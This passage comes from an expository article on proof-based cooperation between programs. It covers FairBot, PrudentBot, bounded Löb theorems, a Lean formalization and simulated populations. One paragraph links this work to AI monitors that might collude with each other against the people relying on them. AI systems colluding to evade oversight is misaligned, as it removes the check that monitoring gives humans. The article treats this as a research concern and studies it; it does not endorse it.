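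Those early probabilities may be poor, but if the agent waits for better ones, it may have learned the prediction by then. A commenter proposed running the inductor for longer before using its probabilities to choose the policy, but this doesn't give a general rule for when to stop. The right moment depends on how much the predictor can work out, and the agent may have to reason about the predictor to find that out.

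## Finite proof searches and cooperation by Löb's theorem

Most of the repaired agents rely on a halting oracle, which no computer can supply. A program that really runs has to end its proof search at some point. In 2012 Slepnev described an agent that works out its own stopping point:

```
def A():
    search S until there is, for each action a,
        a proof of "A()=a implies U()=u" for some u
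    L = the length of the longest proof found
    for each proof in S shorter than 10**L:
        if it proves "A()≠a" for some action a:
            return a
    return the action with the highest u found
```

The second search is the chicken rule with a limit. Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem the first search finds a spurious proof of "A()=2 implies U()=0". A proof must state its conclusion, which refers to the text of U(), so L is probably greater than the length of that text. The natural proof of "A()=2 implies U()=10" follows a few lines of the same text, so it is far shorter than 10^L. Together the two proofs give a short proof of A()≠2. The agent would find it in the second search and take the ten dollars, which is impossible if S is sound. Since this agent uses no oracle, it is enough for S to be consistent. The first search therefore finds no such spurious proof.

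A reader asked why the limit has to be so much larger than L. With a limit of L+1, the second search would catch every spurious proof that begins by deriving A()≠a. The larger limit also covers other spurious proofs, because the natural proof fits within it. Slepnev agreed that L+1 should work in practice and said he chose a fast-growing function mainly to make the agent easier to reason about.

Slepnev conceded that the agent fails where a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the natural one. Suppose that U() computes for so long before returning 10 that the natural proof is longer than 10^L. A spurious proof that derives A()≠2 along the way is still harmless, but the second search may miss a spurious proof that doesn't derive it. He thought that someone could probably construct a world like this, though he had not found one.

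The rule also makes the agent hard to predict. A consistent S has no proof of the agent's action much shorter than 10^L, for the same reason that a sound S has none at all when the rule has no limit. A predictor that searches S only for shorter proofs can't tell what the agent will do. This is a disadvantage when someone will cooperate with the agent only after proving that it cooperates in return.

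### FairBot

The Prisoner's Dilemma again pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an opponent whose text is identical to its own, so two CliqueBots that differ only in a comment defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues instead study FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

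When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof that the other cooperates. Löb's theorem shows that they both cooperate, although mutual defection also looks consistent. Let C₁ be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and C₂ be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. PA ⊢ □C₂ → C₁ and PA ⊢ □C₁ → C₂. Both follow from the programs' texts.
2. PA ⊢ □(C₁ ∧ C₂) → (□C₁ ∧ □C₂). A proof of both sentences gives a proof of each.
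3. PA ⊢ □(C₁ ∧ C₂) → (C₁ ∧ C₂). Lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ C₁ ∧ C₂. Löb's theorem, from line 3.

Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev.

The derivation doesn't require the two programs to have the same source code, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They can also use different formal systems. A FairBot that searches PA plus "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that searches PA plus "PA is consistent", because both systems contain everything that PA proves. However, the first FairBot is not safe. Against an opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, it would prove that the opponent cooperates and so cooperate itself, but the opponent would defect.

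Löb's theorem also explains why an agent takes the five dollars in the five-and-ten problem. In both cases, a program makes a sentence true if S proves it, so S proves it, whether the result is good or bad. If a program defects when it proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, the same four-line proof shows that two copies of it defect against each other.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this loss. It cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests:

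- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1, which is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes because PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so PA could prove that DefectBot cooperates only if PA were inconsistent, which PA+1 rules out. PA alone can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because it would have to prove that FairBot's search fails. PrudentBot also passes its own second test, but it would fail if that test used PA, and two PrudentBots would then defect against each other.

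If an opponent passes the second test, PA can verify the proof that it passed. PA therefore proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation as before. The same argument works for two PrudentBots.

If PA is sound, the first test alone protects PrudentBot from exploitation. A designer can therefore use a stronger system, PA+n, in the second test to cooperate with more opponents without extra risk. But the designer can't drop the second test, because Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot only if it also considers how its opponent treats some third program.

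### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

FairBotₖ is a version of FairBot that can run on a computer because it searches only for proofs of at most k characters. Two copies cooperate with each other if k is large enough, although it may seem that each would search for a proof about the other until its search ran out, and then defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do. All of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself, either by predicting defection or by giving an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that the programs would cooperate because it is better for both.

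The ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't answer the question, because it shows only that a proof exists, not that it has at most k characters. Let □ₖφ mean "S proves φ in at most k characters". Critch's version depends on two costs:

- Writing the number k in binary takes about log k characters, and a proof about FairBotₖ has to mention k.
- Verifying a proof inside S makes it longer. Critch uses a function E to bound this growth: if φ has a proof of at most k characters, S proves □ₖφ in at most E(k) characters. S also has to prove the corresponding formal statement, that □ₖφ implies the provability of □ₖφ in at most E(k) characters.

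The bounded Löb theorem then states: let p(k) be a formula about the number k, and let f be a computable function that eventually exceeds every constant multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c. If

S ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is a threshold K such that

S ⊢ for all k > K, p(k).

Critch estimates that E(k) can be roughly proportional to k in a practical theorem prover, since checking a step mostly means comparing strings. In that case f only has to grow faster than log k. His proof also assumes that S can represent computable functions and can introduce abbreviations, so that long expressions need not be repeated in full.

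The proof follows the original eight lines but keeps track of proof length. Critch chooses a limit g(k) that grows faster than log k but slowly enough for E(g(k)) to stay well below f(k). The diagonal lemma supplies a formula ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". The argument gives a single proof that ψ(k) holds for every sufficiently large k, so the programs need no endless chain of proofs about proofs. Inserting a particular k into this general proof gives a proof of ψ(k) in S and adds only about log k characters. For large k, the resulting proof fits within g(k) characters, so p(k) follows.

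For two copies of FairBotₖ, let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". The program's text implies □ₖp(k) → p(k), so we can take f(k)=k. If k is above the threshold, both programs find a proof of p(k) and cooperate. If k is too small for any such proof, both defect. The theorem doesn't give a value for the threshold.

Critch also proves a result for programs that aren't identical. He calls a program "G-fair" if S proves that it cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation has a proof of at most k+G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. The G(ℓ) term is necessary because a short program can contain a very large search limit, since numbers up to about 2^ℓ can be written in ℓ binary digits. If G grows fast enough for this, any two G-fair programs with sufficiently high limits cooperate with each other.

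This cooperation conflicts with causal decision theory. If two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time, neither answer affects the other. A causal theorist would therefore tell each program to print "defect". Critch replies that no program can get a payoff of 3 from FairBot, since FairBot cooperates only with an opponent it has proved will cooperate.

The bounded theorem also completes the spurious-proof argument for Demski and Garrabrant's agent, whose search has a limit. Suppose the search covers all proofs of up to k characters, and let p(k) be the spurious sentence that the agent makes true by acting on a proof of it. By the bounded theorem, S proves that p(k) holds for every sufficiently large k. Substituting a particular k into this general proof takes few enough characters to stay within the limit, so the agent takes the five dollars for every sufficiently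 large k.

### A machine-checked version

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies the details that Critch left open. Its formal system is PA with two extra constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and a proof's length is its number of symbols. The paper formalizes the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

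A 2022 version of the framework, by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, assumed that S can verify a proof with an amount of work proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove that, in their system, the work is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length. This bound is much weaker, but it suffices because the Löb argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any power of log k is smaller than k once k is large enough. The theorem's proof and the preparations for it take up about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines. AI agents wrote most of the code, but Lean's checker verifies the proofs, so a reader mainly has to check that the definitions describe what they are meant to.

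With this theorem, the proof that two bounded FairBots cooperate no longer depends on an unproved assumption about proof lengths. Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded FairBot DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image, CupodBot, cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. How DupocBot and CupodBot act against each other was an open problem. In this system, swapping the two actions throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image must take opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector if the system is sound, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the search limit.

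They also correct a published claim about a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, you defect". Critch, Dennis and Russell stated that this program cooperates with CooperateBot. But a proof that the program defects also proves that implication, because it makes the antecedent false. The program therefore defects if S proves that it defects, so by the bounded Löb theorem it defects against every opponent once its limit is high enough. The false antecedent leads to the bad action here, as it did with the five dollars.

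#### When a program has to prove that a search failed

PrudentBot is harder to reproduce with a limited search. It has to prove that an opponent such as FairBot defects against DefectBot, which FairBot does only because its own proof search fails. With unlimited searches, PrudentBot can use the consistency axiom of PA+1. With a limit of k symbols, the system can in principle prove that the search failed by checking every proof up to that length, but the resulting proof may be far longer than k.

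The difficulty is determining the length of S's shortest proof of "no proof of at most n symbols yields a contradiction." Each such sentence is provable if S is consistent. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε above 0, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a PrudentBot with the same limit k for both tests cooperates with itself if it can find the required proof of failure within k symbols, and defects if it can't. They don't determine whether it can.

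This is consistent with Barasz and colleagues' expectation that their theorems would hold for bounded programs with suitable parameters. Giving the second test a much higher limit than the first may substitute for using the stronger system PA+1.

#### Experiments with transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also ask which programs would do well in a population. They took eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and used their own proofs to tabulate the outcome of every pairing, because the programs' proof searches would take too long to run. In their simulations, programs that earned more than average became more common. When the programs could fully read each other's code, every simulated population ended in mutual cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. DupocBot sometimes displaced all the others, but it usually survived alongside CooperateBot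 and a program that plays tit for tat.

In a second set of experiments, each program saw only a probability distribution over its possible opponents. It cooperated if the probability of facing an opponent it would cooperate with was at least α. Transparency was measured as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. For α=0.5, full cooperation first became possible at 14% transparency when the signal reflected the programs' behaviour, and at 7% when it reflected the similarity of their source code. For α=1, full cooperation required complete transparency. Every simulated population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation, and none below it did.

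The experimenters were concerned with AI systems that monitor one another, whose cooperation could mean collusion against the people relying on them. Eight small programs are weak evidence about such systems. Some outcomes also depend on the unsolved question of whether proofs of failure fit within the limit. The experimenters assumed that they don't. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation with complete transparency, but partial transparency no longer had a single threshold.

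### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

James Payor found a lemma that can replace Löb's theorem in some proofs of cooperation. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains it for a group, with x standing for "everyone in the group cooperates". The lemma states:

If S ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then S ⊢ x.

Assume the condition. Then:

1. S ⊢ x → (□x → x). This is a tautology.
2. S ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). Necessitation and Distribution, from line 1.
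3. S ⊢ □x → x. Line 2 and the assumption.
4. S ⊢ □(□x → x). Necessitation, from line 3.
5. S ⊢ x. Line 4 and the assumption.

The proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor Iteration. Critch reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that the group cooperates if its cooperation is provable. The lemma then applies to a group that cooperates whenever it can prove itself trustworthy. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives a version for three agents whose proof systems may differ. It estimates that the complete proof takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 if one first proves Löb's theorem.

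A comment under the post gives an even shorter proof of the lemma using possible worlds, the kind of model from which GL's levels come. Suppose x fails at some world. By the condition, □(□x → x) fails there too, so some accessible world v has □x but not x. Since x fails at v, the same reasoning gives a world accessible from v where x fails, which contradicts □x at v. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) applies models of this kind to cooperation between programs.

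Payor's lemma produces no new behaviour in agents with unlimited proof search. By the formalised Löb's theorem, □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x, so an agent that waits for a proof of trustworthiness acts exactly when it can prove x. The lemma matters more for agents whose beliefs don't satisfy Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach's logics, for example, avoid that theorem by dropping Iteration, and he left open whether agents that use them would cooperate. Payor's lemma still holds for belief in any logic that keeps Necessitation and Distribution, so such agents could cooperate if their designer made the group act on the belief that it is trustworthy.

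Payor's lemma is also of interest for reasoning under uncertainty. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) notes that Löb's theorem has no natural counterpart for probabilities, because someone can be confident that their opinion of x is accurate and still consider x very unlikely. The post also calls cooperation by Löb's theorem fragile, because it can depend on which formal system each agent uses, even if both agents think all the systems involved are probably sound. FairBot tolerates such differences fairly well, but an agent that compares what it can prove about each of its actions may not. The post's author hopes for a probabilistic decision procedure based on Payor's lemma but has not found one.

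A program can also simulate its opponent instead of searching for proofs. Two programs that always simulate each other would never finish, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* discusses a version of FairBot that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, and every program above it in the chain then cooperates. With ε=0.01, the chain has 100 runs on average. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes simulation as a third approach beside comparing source code and searching for proofs. Simulation works even against a large neural network about which nobody can prove anything useful, but unlike the proof-based FairBot, the simulating program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε.
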